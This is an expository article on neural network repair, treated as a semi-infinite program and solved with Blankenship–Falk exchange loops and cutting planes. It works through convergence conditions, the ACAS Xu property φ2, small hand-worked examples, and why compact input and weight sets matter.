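# Exchange and cutting-plane methods from semi-infinite programming for neural network repair

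## Network repair as a problem with infinitely many constraints

Neural network repair means changing a trained network's weights so that it satisfies a safety property at every input in some region, while still doing its ordinary job about as well as before. Repair tools mostly work in a loop. One program searches for an input at which the network breaks the property, another adjusts the weights to remove that failure, and they repeat this until the search finds nothing. Mathematicians have used the same alternation since the 1930s on a wider class of problems called semi-infinite programs, which involve choosing finitely many numbers subject to infinitely many conditions. They have proved that the alternation converges under certain hypotheses, but the early proofs are decades older than the networks that people now want to repair.

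### Networks, properties and the safety value

A feed-forward network passes a list of numbers through a chain of layers. Each layer multiplies its input z by a matrix W and adds a vector b. Every layer except the last then applies the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which replaces negative numbers with zero, so a hidden layer computes max(0, Wz + b). The weights, θ, are the entries of all the matrices and vectors in one long list, although the entries of b are strictly called "biases". The network's output at input x is N_θ(x).

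A property consists of an input set X and a set of allowed outputs. The network satisfies the property if N_θ(x) is an allowed output for every x in X. That is a yes-or-no matter, and optimization needs a number. A satisfaction function supplies one: it is any function f of the outputs such that f(y) ≥ 0 exactly when y is allowed. Bauer-Marquart, Boetius and colleagues (2021), in *SpecRepair*, give a recipe for building it. Write the allowed set as inequalities of the form h(y) ≥ 0, joined by "and" and "or". Keep each h as it stands, turn every "and" into a minimum and every "or" into a maximum. The safety value of the network at an input is then

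g(θ,x) = f(N_θ(x)),

and a counterexample is an input in X at which g(θ,x) is negative. The worst-case value is the smallest safety value over the whole input set,

φ(θ) = min over x in X of g(θ,x),

and the network is safe exactly when φ(θ) ≥ 0.

The property determines only the sign of g. A function equal to +1 on allowed outputs and −1 on all others would also meet the definition, but it would be useless for repair because its value would not reflect small improvements in the weights. The recipe with minima and maxima avoids this problem. The choice of g is still partly arbitrary, because if a property combines two inequalities in different units, rescaling one of them can change which input counts as the worst.

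A network small enough to check by hand comes from Zavatteri, Bresolin and Navarin, in *Automated Synthesis of Certified Neural Networks*. It has one input, two hidden neurons and one output:

N(x) = 2 − max(0, 2x + 8) + 5·max(0, −3x − 7).

The property requires inputs at or below zero to give outputs at or below zero, so the safety value is −N(x). At x = −3 the output is 2 − 2 + 10 = 10 and the safety value is −10, so −3 is a counterexample. So is every input below −41/17 (about −2.41). Below −4 the output rises by 15 each time x decreases by 1, so there is no worst input and the minimum in φ(θ) does not exist. If X is restricted to the interval from −5 to 0, the minimum exists. The worst input is then −5, and the worst-case value is −42.

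With this notation the repair problem reads:

minimise J(θ) subject to g(θ,x) ≥ 0 for every x in X.

The objective J keeps the repaired network useful. Without it, a network that always gives the same allowed output would count as a perfect repair. *A Robust Optimisation Perspective on Counterexample-Guided Repair of Neural Networks* (Boetius, Leue and Sutter, 2023) states the problem in this form and mentions two common choices of J: the original training loss and the distance between the new and old weights.

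### A real instance: ACAS Xu and property φ2

ACAS Xu is a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its designers first stored its advice in a lookup table of more than two gigabytes, which is uncomfortably large for certified avionics hardware. They then explored replacing the table with 45 small networks that together need less than three megabytes. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, used these networks to test a new verifier, and they have been a standard test case ever since. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026), an extension of *Reluplex* for convolutional networks, cites the ACAS Xu results as a sign that the technique can handle real networks.

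Each network takes five inputs: the distance and angle to the other aircraft (the intruder), the intruder's heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. It returns five scores, one for "clear of conflict", which means carry on, and one each for a weak left, strong left, weak right, and strong right turn. The system recommends the action with the lowest score. There are 45 networks, one for each combination of five possible previous advisories and nine values of the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation.

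The network has six hidden layers of 50 neurons between its inputs and outputs. The first has 5·50 + 50 = 300 weights and biases, the next five have 50·50 + 50 = 2,550 each, and the output layer has 50·5 + 5 = 255. In total, θ contains 13,305 numbers.

The property that most of these networks break has the label φ2 (the letter has nothing to do with the worst-case value φ(θ)). It concerns an intruder that is far away and slow: at least 55,947.691 feet off, roughly ten and a half miles, and flying at no more than 60 feet per second while the aircraft itself does at least 1,145. Under those conditions "clear of conflict" must never have the largest score, which would make it the least advisable action of all. If y₁ is that score, the safety value is

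g(θ,x) = max(y₂, y₃, y₄, y₅) − y₁.

The maximum must exclude y₁, because if it included all five scores, the formula could never be negative and every network would pass. Boetius and colleagues print the formula with all five scores, but the version in Bauer-Marquart and colleagues correctly omits y₁.

Katz and colleagues checked φ2 on 36 of the networks and found counterexamples in 35. The networks are strongly biased towards repeating the previous advisory, even when the intruder is far away, and this behaviour was later judged acceptable. φ2 is therefore mainly useful as a benchmark for repair methods. Boetius and colleagues repaired 34 networks that violate it. They had no access to the original training data, so their J compares the scores of the repaired network with those of the original at randomly sampled inputs.

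### Why testing on a grid is not enough

Replacing X with a large finite set of test inputs simplifies the problem but can miss faults between those inputs. Certification work on the system had used 1.5 million simulated encounters, which Katz and colleagues call insufficient for proving that a continuous network has no faulty behaviour. Spreading 1.5 million points evenly over five input dimensions would give about 17 per axis.

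More points would not settle the matter either. Take any input a on the real line and any width δ > 0, however small. Three ReLU neurons are enough to build the function

T(x) = max(0, x − a + δ) − 2·max(0, x − a) + max(0, x − a − δ),

which is zero everywhere except within δ of a, where it forms a little tent of height δ. A large output weight makes the tent as tall as one likes. Place it between two neighbouring grid points, subtract it from the safety value, and the network passes every test while failing badly in the gap. A finer grid only calls for a narrower tent.

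If g changes by at most L per unit of distance, and every input in X lies within r of a grid point, then safety values of at least L·r on the grid guarantee safety throughout X. But simple bounds on L are products of per-layer bounds and tend to be far too large for a deep network, and the number of grid points grows exponentially with the input dimension. Repair makes the problem worse because it changes the weights, and an optimizer constrained only at the grid points can lower J by reducing safety between them.

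A complete verifier checks whole regions of inputs. *Reluplex* treats each ReLU as either active (it passes its input through) or inactive (it returns zero), and splits the problem into cases only when necessary. This can rule out what Katz and colleagues call "irregularities hiding between the discrete points", but it takes a lot of computation. They prove that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete, and their runs on the 35 networks that violate φ2 took about 23 hours in total.

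Verification is also one half of repair. The infinitely many constraints g(θ,x) ≥ 0 are equivalent to the single constraint φ(θ) ≥ 0, but evaluating φ(θ) for fixed weights requires solving an optimization problem to find the input with the smallest safety value. This is the inner problem, and the search for better weights is the outer problem. Certifying a network requires only the sign of φ(θ), so an early-exit verifier stops at the first counterexample, however slight the violation, whereas an optimal verifier continues until it finds the most-violating one. This difference affects only running time in certification, but it matters more for the convergence of a repair loop.

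### The vocabulary of semi-infinite programming

López and Still (2005), in *Semi-infinite programming*, define a semi-infinite program as an optimization problem in which finitely many variables appear in infinitely many constraints. The task is to minimise f(x) subject to g(x,t) ≥ 0 for every t in an infinite index set T. Network repair fits this definition exactly, with the weights as the variables and the input set as the index set. Optimization texts use x for the variables, while machine learning uses it for the input. Many of the classical texts also write the constraint as g ≤ 0, so the worst index in those texts maximises g, whereas the worst input here minimises it.

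In the theorems, a point is feasible if it satisfies all the constraints. A global minimiser is a feasible point with the lowest objective value of all feasible points, while a local minimiser only has to have the lowest value among the feasible points close to it. Gradient descent, which almost all network training uses, in general guarantees at best a local minimiser.

A function is continuous if a small enough change in its arguments changes its value as little as one likes. Sums, products and maxima of continuous functions are continuous, so the safety value of a ReLU network, built as described above from continuous inequalities, is continuous in the weights and the input together.

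A set of points in finitely many dimensions is compact if it is bounded and contains its own boundary. A continuous function always attains a minimum on a nonempty compact set. The two-neuron network's input set was not compact until its inputs had a lower limit. The input set of property φ2, as written, is not compact either, because it has no upper limit on the distance. Boetius and colleagues point out that each ACAS Xu network has a bounded input domain, and intersecting that domain with the property's input set gives a closed box.

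A set is convex if it contains the straight segment between any two of its points, and a function is convex if the segment between any two points of its graph never falls below the graph. A convex problem minimises a convex function over a convex set, so every local minimiser is global. Networks break convexity because weights in successive layers multiply each other. For example, suppose the network a·max(0, b·x) must output at most 1 at x = 1. The weights (a, b) = (4, ¼) and (¼, 4) both give exactly 1, but their average gives about 4.5. The weights that satisfy the constraint therefore do not form a convex set, even with one constraint and two weights.

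### From Remez to network repair

The oldest problem of this type is Chebyshev approximation, which seeks the polynomial of a given degree whose largest error over an interval is as small as possible. The polynomial has finitely many coefficients, but the error bound must hold at every point of the interval. In 1934 Remez approached the problem by fitting the polynomial on a few points, finding where the error was largest, and adding that point to the set. *On the linear convergence rates of exchange and continuous methods* (Flinth, de Gournay and Weiss, 2019) traces exchange algorithms back to this work. The name "exchange" refers to points entering and leaving the set, though authors also use it for versions that only add points.

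Cutting planes had a separate origin. Wolfe (1961), in *Accelerating the Cutting Plane Method for Nonlinear Programming*, describes Kelley's method, published the year before, as applying linear programming to a sequence of local linearizations of a convex problem. A convex function never falls below its tangent planes, so a tangent plane can cut off the current infeasible point without losing any feasible one. Charnes, Cooper and Kortanek coined the term "semi-infinite program" in 1962, and according to López and Still, the first numerical methods for applied problems followed in the early 1970s.

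The most important paper for repair is *Infinitely constrained optimization problems* (Blankenship and Falk, 1976). Its "generalized cutting-plane algorithm" adds the violated constraint itself rather than a tangent to it. In repair, the cut is g(θ,x) ≥ 0 for one counterexample x. Safe weights satisfy that inequality by definition, so the cut never removes a safe network, even if the problem is nonconvex. Blankenship and Falk proved convergence for continuous functions on compact sets and needed convexity only for a variant that discards old constraints. *Computing T-optimal designs via nested semi-infinite programming and twofold adaptive discretization*, a 2022 paper on experimental design, still calls their algorithm the most prominent in the field.

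Repair loops were developed separately from semi-infinite programming, around verifiers. Pulina and Tacchella retrained networks on counterexamples in 2010, when verifiers could handle about 20 hidden neurons. *Reluplex* raised that limit to 300, and more ambitious repair methods followed. Goldberger and colleagues used a verifier to compute the new weights in 2020, and *SpecRepair* added a penalty for each counterexample to the training loss. Zavatteri and colleagues adapted their loop from program synthesis and warn that it may run forever, because counterexamples can come from uncountably many inputs.

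In 2023, Boetius and colleagues identified the repair loop with an algorithm from robust optimization, which looks for decisions that stay feasible for every possible value of some uncertain data. They used this connection to study whether the loop must end. López and Still had already listed robust optimization among the applications of semi-infinite programming, so the older theory also applies to repair wherever its hypotheses hold.

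Those hypotheses are demanding. Bigi and Tomassini (2026), in *Exact penalty methods with adaptive discretization for nonsmooth semi-infinite optimization*, observe that existing methods of this family often rely on a global minimiser at every round, which is restrictive when the problem is neither smooth nor convex. A repair tool uses gradient descent to minimise a training loss over 13,305 weights, each of which can take any real value. Which of the classical conditions still hold when the variables are network weights, and what can replace those that fail?

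## The exchange loop and what its convergence proof needs

The classical convergence guarantee for the repair loop has a short proof that uses each condition at a particular step. Working out how the guarantee changes when a condition fails therefore requires going through the loop and the proof in some detail.

### The loop, round by round

Let Θ be the set of weights from which the outer problem may choose, and let X be the input set, as before. The loop keeps a finite list of counterexamples, which may start empty. Round k has three steps:

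1. Solve the outer problem: find weights θₖ in Θ that minimise J(θ) subject to g(θ,x) ≥ 0 for every x on the list. If no weights in Θ satisfy all these cuts, stop, because the repair problem has no solution.
2. Solve the inner problem: find an input xₖ in X that minimises g(θₖ,x). The safety value there is the worst-case value φ(θₖ).
3. If φ(θₖ) ≥ 0, stop and return θₖ. Otherwise add xₖ to the list and begin round k+1.

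This is Blankenship and Falk's algorithm in the notation of repair. The version in López and Still allows a round to add several cuts, one for each locally worst input, as long as the globally worst input is among them. Mutapcic and Boyd (2009), in *Cutting-set methods for robust convex optimization with pessimizing oracles*, call the two halves of a round "optimization" and "pessimization", since the inner problem is a search for the worst case. They also treat several families of constraints at once, which in repair means several safety properties. Each round may then add one cut per violated property, although their proof needs only the cut for the worst violation overall.

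Boetius and colleagues write the repair loop in almost the same form, but their step 1 requires only a local minimiser of the outer problem. They credit Goldberger and colleagues with introducing a similar loop in 2020.

A problem from Seidel and Küfer (2019), in *An adaptive discretization method solving semi-infinite optimization problems*, is small enough to run by hand. It is not a neural network, but it has the same structure. There are two weights, u and v, each between −1 and 1, and one input x, also between −1 and 1. With the signs changed to match the convention here, the safety value and the cost are

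g = v − 2ux + x² and J = 1.5v − u.

For fixed weights the worst input is x = u, where the safety value is v − u². The safe weights are therefore those with v ≥ u², on or above a parabola. The cheapest of them is u = 1/3, v = 1/9, at a cost of −1/6. Starting with an empty list, the loop produces these rounds:

| Round | Weights (u, v) | Cost J | Worst input | Worst-case value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
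| 0 | (1, −1) | −2.5 | 1 | −2 |
| 1 | (0, −1) | −1.5 | 0 | −1 |
| 2 | (1/2, 0) | −0.5 | 1/2 | −1/4 |
| 3 | (1/4, 0) | −0.25 | 1/4 | −1/16 |
| 4 | (3/8, 1/8) | −0.1875 | 3/8 | −1/64 |
| 5 | (5/16, 3/32) | −0.1719 | 5/16 | −1/256 |

Round 0 has no cuts, so the solution to the outer problem is the corner of the square with the lowest objective value. The worst input at that corner is x = 1, which gives the cut v ≥ 2u − 1. Round 1 minimizes the objective subject to this cut, and later rounds continue in the same way. The objective value rises towards −1/6 without reaching it and the violation shrinks towards zero, but every set of weights in the table is unsafe.

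### The theorem

Suppose that Θ and X are compact, that J and g are continuous, and that the loop finds a global minimiser of both the outer problem and the inner problem in every round. If the repair problem has a solution in Θ, then either the loop stops after finitely many rounds and returns a minimiser of the repair problem, or it runs forever and every limit point of the weights θₖ is such a minimiser.

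A limit point of a sequence is a point to which some subsequence converges. A sequence in a compact set has at least one limit point, but it may have several. Several can easily occur with neural networks, because swapping two hidden neurons, together with their incoming and outgoing weights, leaves the network's function unchanged. If J depends only on that function and Θ contains the swapped weights, the swapped version of an optimal network is also optimal, and the iterates could keep alternating between the two. If the minimiser is unique, there is only one possible limit point, and the whole sequence converges to it. *Approximate solutions of convex semi-infinite optimization problems in finitely many iterations* (2021) uses this step to turn a result about limit points into convergence of the whole sequence.

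López and Still state that the distance from θₖ to the set of minimisers goes to zero. They require only that the weights satisfying the starting cuts form a compact set, which is slightly weaker than requiring Θ to be compact. Jungen, Djelassi and Mitsos (2021) relax the assumptions further in *Adaptive discretization-based algorithms for semi-infinite programs with unbounded variables* and cover certain problems with unbounded variables, but they warn that their weakest assumptions may be hard to verify in advance.

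### Convexity is not one of the conditions

The loop does not need convexity to converge, though descriptions of the loop often list it as a condition. Blankenship and Falk needed convexity only for the variant that discards old cuts.

Much of the writing on the exchange loop concerns convex problems. In their study of robust convex optimization, Mutapcic and Boyd assume that the constraints are convex in the decision variables so that the optimization step is tractable, but they point out that their convergence proof does not use this assumption. *Recent Advances in Nonconvex Semi-infinite Programming* (2021) surveys some twenty years of deterministic algorithms that make no convexity assumptions, and according to *Bounding-Focused Discretization Methods for the Global Optimization of Nonconvex Semi-Infinite Programs* (2023), most approaches to global minimisation build on Blankenship and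 Falk's loop.

Tractability is still a serious problem, because the theorem assumes a global minimiser of the outer problem in every round, and without convexity that can take a very long time to find. An example in *Computing T-optimal designs via nested semi-infinite programming and twofold adaptive discretization* involves choosing experiments that best distinguish two models of an enzyme reaction. Its outer problem has seven variables, whereas an ACAS Xu network has 13,305 weights. Blankenship and Falk's loop took 16,512 seconds, or more than four and a half hours, while a new method that avoids most of the nonconvex work took 7 seconds. The paper attributes the loop's slowness to solving the outer problem to global optimality.

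The theorem therefore covers a nonconvex repair problem as long as step 1 can be carried out. The difficulty is that step 1 requires a global minimiser, so it matters a great deal which parts of the proof rely on global minimality.

### Why the limit points are safe

Suppose the loop never stops, and let θ* be a limit point of its weights. Infinitely many iterates lie near θ*, so two late iterates can have almost the same weights. The later one satisfies the cut that the earlier one produced, so the earlier one must nearly satisfy it too. Since that cut came from the earlier iterate's worst input, that iterate is nearly safe at every other input as well.

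To make this exact, pick a subsequence of rounds in which the weights converge to θ*. The counterexamples from those rounds all lie in the compact set X, so some of them converge to an input x* in X. Drop all the other rounds and renumber the ones that remain, so that θₖ → θ* and xₖ → x*. The rounds are still in their original order, and each network still satisfies the cuts from all earlier rounds. Now take any input x in X. Then

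g(θ*,x) = lim g(θₖ,x) ≥ lim g(θₖ,xₖ) = g(θ*,x*) = lim g(θₖ₊₁,xₖ) ≥ 0.

The equalities all follow from continuity. In the second and third, the weights and the input both change, so g must be jointly continuous. The first inequality holds because xₖ is the worst input for θₖ, so no other input has a lower safety value. This step requires an exact solution to the inner problem. The last inequality holds because θₖ₊₁ satisfies the cut from xₖ. Since x was arbitrary, θ* is safe.

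This chain of comparisons follows Seidel and Küfer. López and Still reach the same conclusion through the continuity of φ. Harwood, Papageorgiou and Trespalacios (2019), in *A note on semi-infinite program bounding methods*, use uniform continuity, which means that one bound on how fast g can change holds for all weights and inputs. Their argument also shows that the worst-case values φ(θₖ) tend to zero over the whole run. Every g(θₖ,xₖ) is negative, or the loop would have stopped, so the limit g(θ*,x*) cannot be positive. The chain shows that it cannot be negative either, so it is zero. Mutapcic and Boyd develop the same crowding argument into a bound on the number of rounds.

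For repair, this means that φ(θ*) = 0. The limit network satisfies the property with no margin, because its safety value at x* is exactly on the boundary between safe and unsafe. In the two-weight example, the limit (1/3, 1/9) lies on the parabola.

This part of the proof uses neither the cost J nor convexity. It requires only that θₖ lies in Θ and satisfies the earlier cuts, so θₖ could be a local minimizer, a point where an optimizer stopped without converging, or a random draw from the weights that satisfy the cuts. Seidel and Küfer use this to prove that limit points are safe for a modified algorithm whose iterates need only be stationary points, where no small step gives a first-order improvement. They remark that the same proof works for the original loop. This half of the theorem therefore also applies to a repair tool that trains by gradient descent, provided that the training satisfies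 every cut and the other conditions hold.

Even if the limit point is safe, the loop may never produce a safe network to use on an aircraft. If the loop never stops, every network it produces is unsafe, because a safe one would have ended the run. *Bounding-Focused Discretization Methods for the Global Optimization of Nonconvex Semi-Infinite Programs* notes that the loop may fail to produce a feasible point in finitely many rounds, and that global optimization algorithms use separate techniques to generate one.

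### Why the limit points are optimal

Each outer problem is a relaxation of the full problem. It keeps the cost J but imposes only finitely many of the constraints, so every safe network in Θ remains feasible.

Let J* be the lowest cost of any safe network in Θ. This minimum exists. The limit point θ* is safe, so there is at least one safe network, and because g is continuous, the safe networks form a closed part of the compact set Θ, on which the continuous function J attains its minimum. A global minimiser of the outer problem costs no more than any other weights that satisfy the cuts, including the cheapest safe network. Hence J(θₖ) ≤ J* in every round. Along the subsequence that converges to θ*,

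J(θ*) = lim J(θₖ) ≤ J*.

But θ* is safe, so J(θ*) ≥ J*. Hence J(θ*) = J*, and θ* is a minimiser of the repair problem.

Each new cut can only shrink the set of weights from which the outer problem chooses, so J(θₖ) never falls from one round to the next, and over the whole run it rises towards J*. The table shows this rise, from −2.5 towards −1/6. Every round also gives a lower bound on the value of J for any repair, which is useful even before the loop finishes. For example, if J is the distance from the original weights and a round ends with J(θₖ) = 0.8, then no safe network in Θ is closer to the original than 0.8, and a user who would tolerate a distance of at most 0.5 can stop looking.

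The bound J(θₖ) ≤ J* is valid only if the outer solution θₖ is global, as *Bounding-Focused Discretization Methods for the Global Optimization of Nonconvex Semi-Infinite Programs* stresses. The objective value at a local minimiser may exceed J*. Similarly, step 1 shows that no safe network exists in Θ only if an exact solver proves that no weights satisfy the cuts. Gradient descent can fail to find such weights even when they exist.

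A nearly global outer solution weakens the convergence result less. *Approximate solutions of convex semi-infinite optimization problems in finitely many iterations* applies the same argument to outer solutions whose objective value is within some error δₖ of the minimum. The inequality becomes J(θₖ) ≤ J* + δₖ. If the errors shrink to zero, the limit points are still optimal. If they only stay below some fixed δ, the objective value at a limit point is at most δ above that of the best repair. The paper deals with convex problems, but this step would also hold without convexity. It does need a guaranteed bound on the error, which ordinary network training does not provide.

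### What the loop returns when it stops

Boetius and colleagues prove that if the loop stops, the weights it returns, θ̄, are a minimiser of the full problem. The loop stopped because φ(θ̄) ≥ 0, so θ̄ is safe. It also minimises J among all weights that satisfy the cuts. Every safe network satisfies the cuts, so none has a lower value of J than θ̄.

This argument takes no limits, so it does not need compact sets or continuous functions. It does not need the *worst* counterexample either. If a complete verifier reports that there is no counterexample, the network is safe, even if the verifier does not search for the most-violating input. The result is therefore still optimal if the loop stops when using an early-exit verifier.

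In the two-weight example, the loop never stops. If it did, it would stop at the unique minimiser, where u = 1/3. Seidel and Küfer show that from round 2 onwards each new u is the average of two earlier ones. Starting from 1 and 0, repeated averaging gives only fractions whose denominator is a power of two, so u never equals 1/3.

Local outer minimisers matter more for repair, because training normally finds nothing better. Boetius and colleagues observe that their proof covers this case. Suppose that θ̄ has the lowest objective value of all the weights within some distance r of θ̄ that satisfy the cuts. Every safe network satisfies the cuts, so θ̄ also has the lowest objective value of the safe networks within distance r. The loop then returns a local minimiser of the repair problem, with the same radius r.

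How useful that is depends on the local minimiser. A simple example is a network with one neuron and one weight, N(x) = max(0, wx), for inputs between 0 and 1. The property requires outputs of at most 1/2, but the training target at x = 1 is 1, so J = (N(1) − 1)². Without cuts, the best weight is w = 1. The network then violates the property most at x = 1, which gives the cut w ≤ 1/2. The best weight that satisfies this cut is w = 1/2, where J = 1/4. This network satisfies the property, so the loop stops with the best possible repair.

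Now suppose the optimizer overshoots while removing the counterexample and lands at w = −1. The neuron then returns zero for every input. The cut holds and the objective is 1. Small changes in w don't change the output, so the objective is constant near this point, which is therefore a local minimiser by the definition. The verifier finds no counterexample, and the loop stops with a network that is safe and locally optimal but useless. This is consistent with the proposition, which in the local case guarantees nothing about better repairs farther away.

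With local minimisers, the guarantee is also weaker for an infinite run than for one that stops. Each iterate minimises the objective only within some radius, and these radii can shrink to zero over the rounds, so the limit point need not be a local minimiser. Seidel and Küfer prove a weaker result for their modified algorithm, that the limit is stationary if the iterates are. Their proof assumes twice continuously differentiable functions and further regularity at the limit point. ReLU networks do not meet the first assumption because they have kinks.

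### Cutting planes and cutting surfaces

The proof does not depend on the shape of a cut. In weight space, a cut keeps the weights on one side of a boundary and removes those on the other, including those of the network that produced the counterexample. If g(θ,x) is linear in the weights (plus perhaps a constant) when x is fixed at the counterexample, the boundary is flat, so the cut keeps a half-space and the loop is a cutting-plane method. Mutapcic and Boyd identify the loop in this case with Kelley's method, and they suggest the name "cutting-surface method" when the boundary is curved.

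The cuts in the two-weight example are flat. For a fixed input x, the cut is v ≥ 2xu − x², and its boundary is a straight line in the (u, v) plane that touches the parabola v = u² from below. The loop gradually approximates the parabola with these tangents. In network repair, cuts are flat when only the last layer may change and the property is a single linear inequality on the outputs.

If several layers change at once, the cuts can be curved. In the earlier example a·max(0, bx), requiring an output of at most 1 at x = 1 gives the cut ab ≤ 1 for positive b, and its boundary is a hyperbola. A solver that handles half-spaces easily may have great difficulty with a few hundred curved cuts.

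An obvious remedy is to replace each curved cut with its tangent at the current weights. Mutapcic and Boyd describe this for convex constraints, where the proof still holds because the tangent removes no feasible point. If every constraint is linearized this way, the outer problem becomes a linear program. They still advise against it when a solver can handle the original constraint efficiently, because the linear version typically converges more slowly.

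For networks there is a worse problem than slowness. Suppose that the current weights are a = 2 and b = 2. The output at x = 1 is 4 and the safety value is 1 − 4 = −3. Both partial derivatives of the safety value are −2, so the linearised cut is

−3 − 2(a − 2) − 2(b − 2) ≥ 0, or a + b ≤ 2.5.

The weights (4, ¼) give an output of exactly 1, which is allowed, but the linearised cut excludes them because they add up to 4.25. If the original network was close to (4, ¼), that may have been the best repair available. The cut also allows the weights (1.25, 1.25), although their output of about 1.56 is unsafe.

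The optimality argument fails once a cut can remove safe networks. The outer problem is then no longer a relaxation, so J(θₖ) may exceed J*, and a network that the loop returns may not be even a local minimiser of the repair problem. The outer problem may also become infeasible although safe networks exist. The argument that limit points are safe still works for linearised cuts, as long as the slopes of g stay bounded, because a tangent is a good approximation for two iterates that lie close together. The original cut g(θ,x) ≥ 0 avoids these problems, but its boundary is curved.

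### The conditions and what each one does

| Condition | Its job in the proof |
|---|---|
| The input set X is compact | A worst input exists in every round, and the counterexamples have a limit x* in X |
| The weight set Θ is compact | The outer problem has a minimiser whenever its cuts are compatible, and the weights have a limit point |
| g is continuous in weights and input together | The safety value at the limit is the limit of the safety values, and the safe networks form a closed set |
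| J is continuous | The outer problem and the repair problem have minimisers, and the cost of a limit point is the limit of the costs |
| The inner solution is globally worst | A bound on the safety value at one input covers all inputs |
| Each new network satisfies every earlier cut | The violations shrink to zero as the iterates crowd together |
| No cut removes a safe network | The outer problem is a relaxation, so the best repair always remains available to it |
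| The outer solution is a global minimiser | The cost never exceeds J*, which makes limit points optimal and makes the network returned on stopping a global minimiser |

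## Keeping the inputs and the weights bounded

Before running any solver, a user can check whether the input and weight sets are compact and whether the safety value is continuous, because these conditions depend only on the repair problem. The input set is usually compact, but the weight set normally isn't unless someone restricts the weights to a compact set.

### Bounded inputs

Most specifications give every input a lower and an upper limit, so the set of allowed inputs is a compact box. Bauer-Marquart and colleagues assume this form throughout. This form includes robustness properties for image classifiers, which require the classification to stay the same when each pixel changes by at most a fixed amount. Property φ2 also has this form once it includes the ACAS Xu networks' own input limits.

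Without bounded inputs the loop can run in the wrong direction forever, even with perfect solvers. Boetius and colleagues prove this with a small network that has one adjustable weight θ, one input x and two outputs, [−θ]⁺ and [θ − x]⁺, where [z]⁺ means max(0, z). The two outputs must add up to at least 1 at every real x, and the cost is the first output:

minimise [−θ]⁺ subject to [θ − x]⁺ + [−θ]⁺ − 1 ≥ 0 for every real x.

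If θ is greater than −1, any sufficiently large x makes the first term zero, and the second term is below 1, so the network is unsafe. If θ ≤ −1, the second term alone makes the network safe. The best repair is therefore θ = −1, with an objective value of 1.

The loop starts with no cuts, so every θ ≥ 0 has an objective value of 0. Suppose the solver returns θ = 0. All inputs x ≥ 0 then tie for the worst, with a safety value of −1, so suppose the verifier returns x = 0. The resulting cut is |θ| ≥ 1. Both θ = −1, with an objective value of 1, and θ = 1, with an objective value of 0, satisfy it, and the solver returns θ = 1. The next counterexample is x = 1, which pushes θ to 2, and so on. The last column of the table shows the run when x must lie between −3 and 3.

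| Round | Weight θ | Worst-case value, all real x | Worst-case value, x from −3 to 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| 2 | 2 | −1 | −1 |
| 3 | 3 | −1 | −1 |
| 4 | 4 | −1 | 0 (stop) |

Choosing differently among tied worst inputs does not help. Every worst input is at least as large as the current θ, and the cut it produces forces any free solution to be larger by at least 1. The weights keep moving away from −1, and neither they nor the counterexamples have a limit point, so the convergence proof does not apply. A gradient-based tool would stall even earlier, as Boetius and colleagues observe about a two-weight version of the problem, because the safety value is flat around the worst inputs and the gradient gives no direction. The architecture is unusual, but they also describe a fully connected network that behaves the same way when only one of its weights may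 change.

If x is restricted to the interval from −B to B, for a whole number B, the slow run above ends after B + 1 cuts. At θ = B + 1 the worst input is x = B, where the safety value is zero. If the verifier breaks ties in favour of x = B, the run ends after a single cut.

However, the loop does not return θ = −1, because θ = B + 1 is also safe on the bounded interval and is now a better repair, with an objective value of zero. That repair would fail at x = B + 1. The limits on the inputs are therefore part of the specification and have to cover every input the system can receive in use.

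Bounding the weights instead would also stop this run, but it is not enough in general. In the two-weight version, the constraint is [θ₁x + θ₂]⁺ + [θ₁θ₂]⁺ − 1 ≥ 0 for every real x, and the cost is [θ₁θ₂]⁺. If θ₂ stays at 2 and θ₁ starts at −1, the loop can produce the counterexamples 2, 4, 8, … and the weights θ₁ = −1/2, −1/4, −1/8, …, all at zero cost. These weights stay bounded and converge to (0, 2), which is safe and optimal. Yet the worst-case value φ is −1 in every round and jumps to +1 at the limit, so the size of the violation does not shrink as the loop gets close. On a compact input set, φ is continuous and cannot jump this way.

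### Why a training loss does not bound the weights

The set of all weights is unbounded, and a training loss does not confine the search to a bounded region. For any t > 0, max(0, tz) = t·max(0, z), so multiplying the weights and biases of one ReLU layer by t and dividing the next layer's weight matrix by t leaves the network's function unchanged. Martinet and Bungert (2026), in *On the (non-)closedness of the set of ReLU networks*, note that every optimal network therefore has versions with arbitrarily large weights. A solver could return a version with larger weights in each round. The functions might then converge while the weights had no limit point, in which case a theorem about limit points would guarantee nothing.

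Rescaling the layers to a standard size would remove this ambiguity, but large weights are sometimes unavoidable. The textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) gives the example max(0, nx + 1) − max(0, nx). As n grows, this two-neuron network approaches a function that steps from 0 to 1 at x = 0. Its squared error, integrated from −1 to 1, is 1/(3n), which approaches zero only as n goes to infinity. No network of any size reaches zero error, because the step is discontinuous.

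A continuous target does not always keep the weights bounded. Martinet and Bungert construct one for networks with two hidden layers of 4 and 6 neurons, trained on the target's values and slopes. The loss can get arbitrarily close to zero but never reaches it, and the weights diverge along every sequence of networks whose loss tends to zero.

Both examples measure the error over a continuum of inputs, but classifiers have the same problem with the finite training sets used in practice. If a network already classifies every training example correctly, multiplying its last layer by larger and larger factors keeps lowering the cross-entropy, the usual classification loss. In a robustness property, the safety value is the score of the correct class minus the highest rival score, so the same factor multiplies it without changing its sign. All the cuts remain satisfied while the loss falls towards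 a value it never attains. The outer problem then has no minimiser, so the loop cannot complete even its first step exactly.

### Distance, weight decay or an explicit ball

One remedy is to minimise J(θ) = ‖θ − θ⁰‖, the distance from the original weights θ⁰. For example, *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (2021) uses linear programming to find the smallest change to a single layer. If some safe network lies at distance R from θ⁰, then a global minimiser of the outer problem is no farther from θ⁰ than the best repair, which is at most R away. Every iterate therefore lies in the compact ball of radius R around θ⁰.

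Weight decay works similarly. It adds a penalty (λ/2)‖θ‖² to a nonnegative training loss. If their sum is at most c, so is the penalty, and therefore ‖θ‖ ≤ √(2c/λ), as *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity* (2025) shows in its analysis of training. With c = 0.5 and λ = 0.0001, the norm is at most 100. In repair, c can be the value of this sum for any known safe network. But weight decay pulls the weights towards zero, while a repair should usually stay close to the original network.

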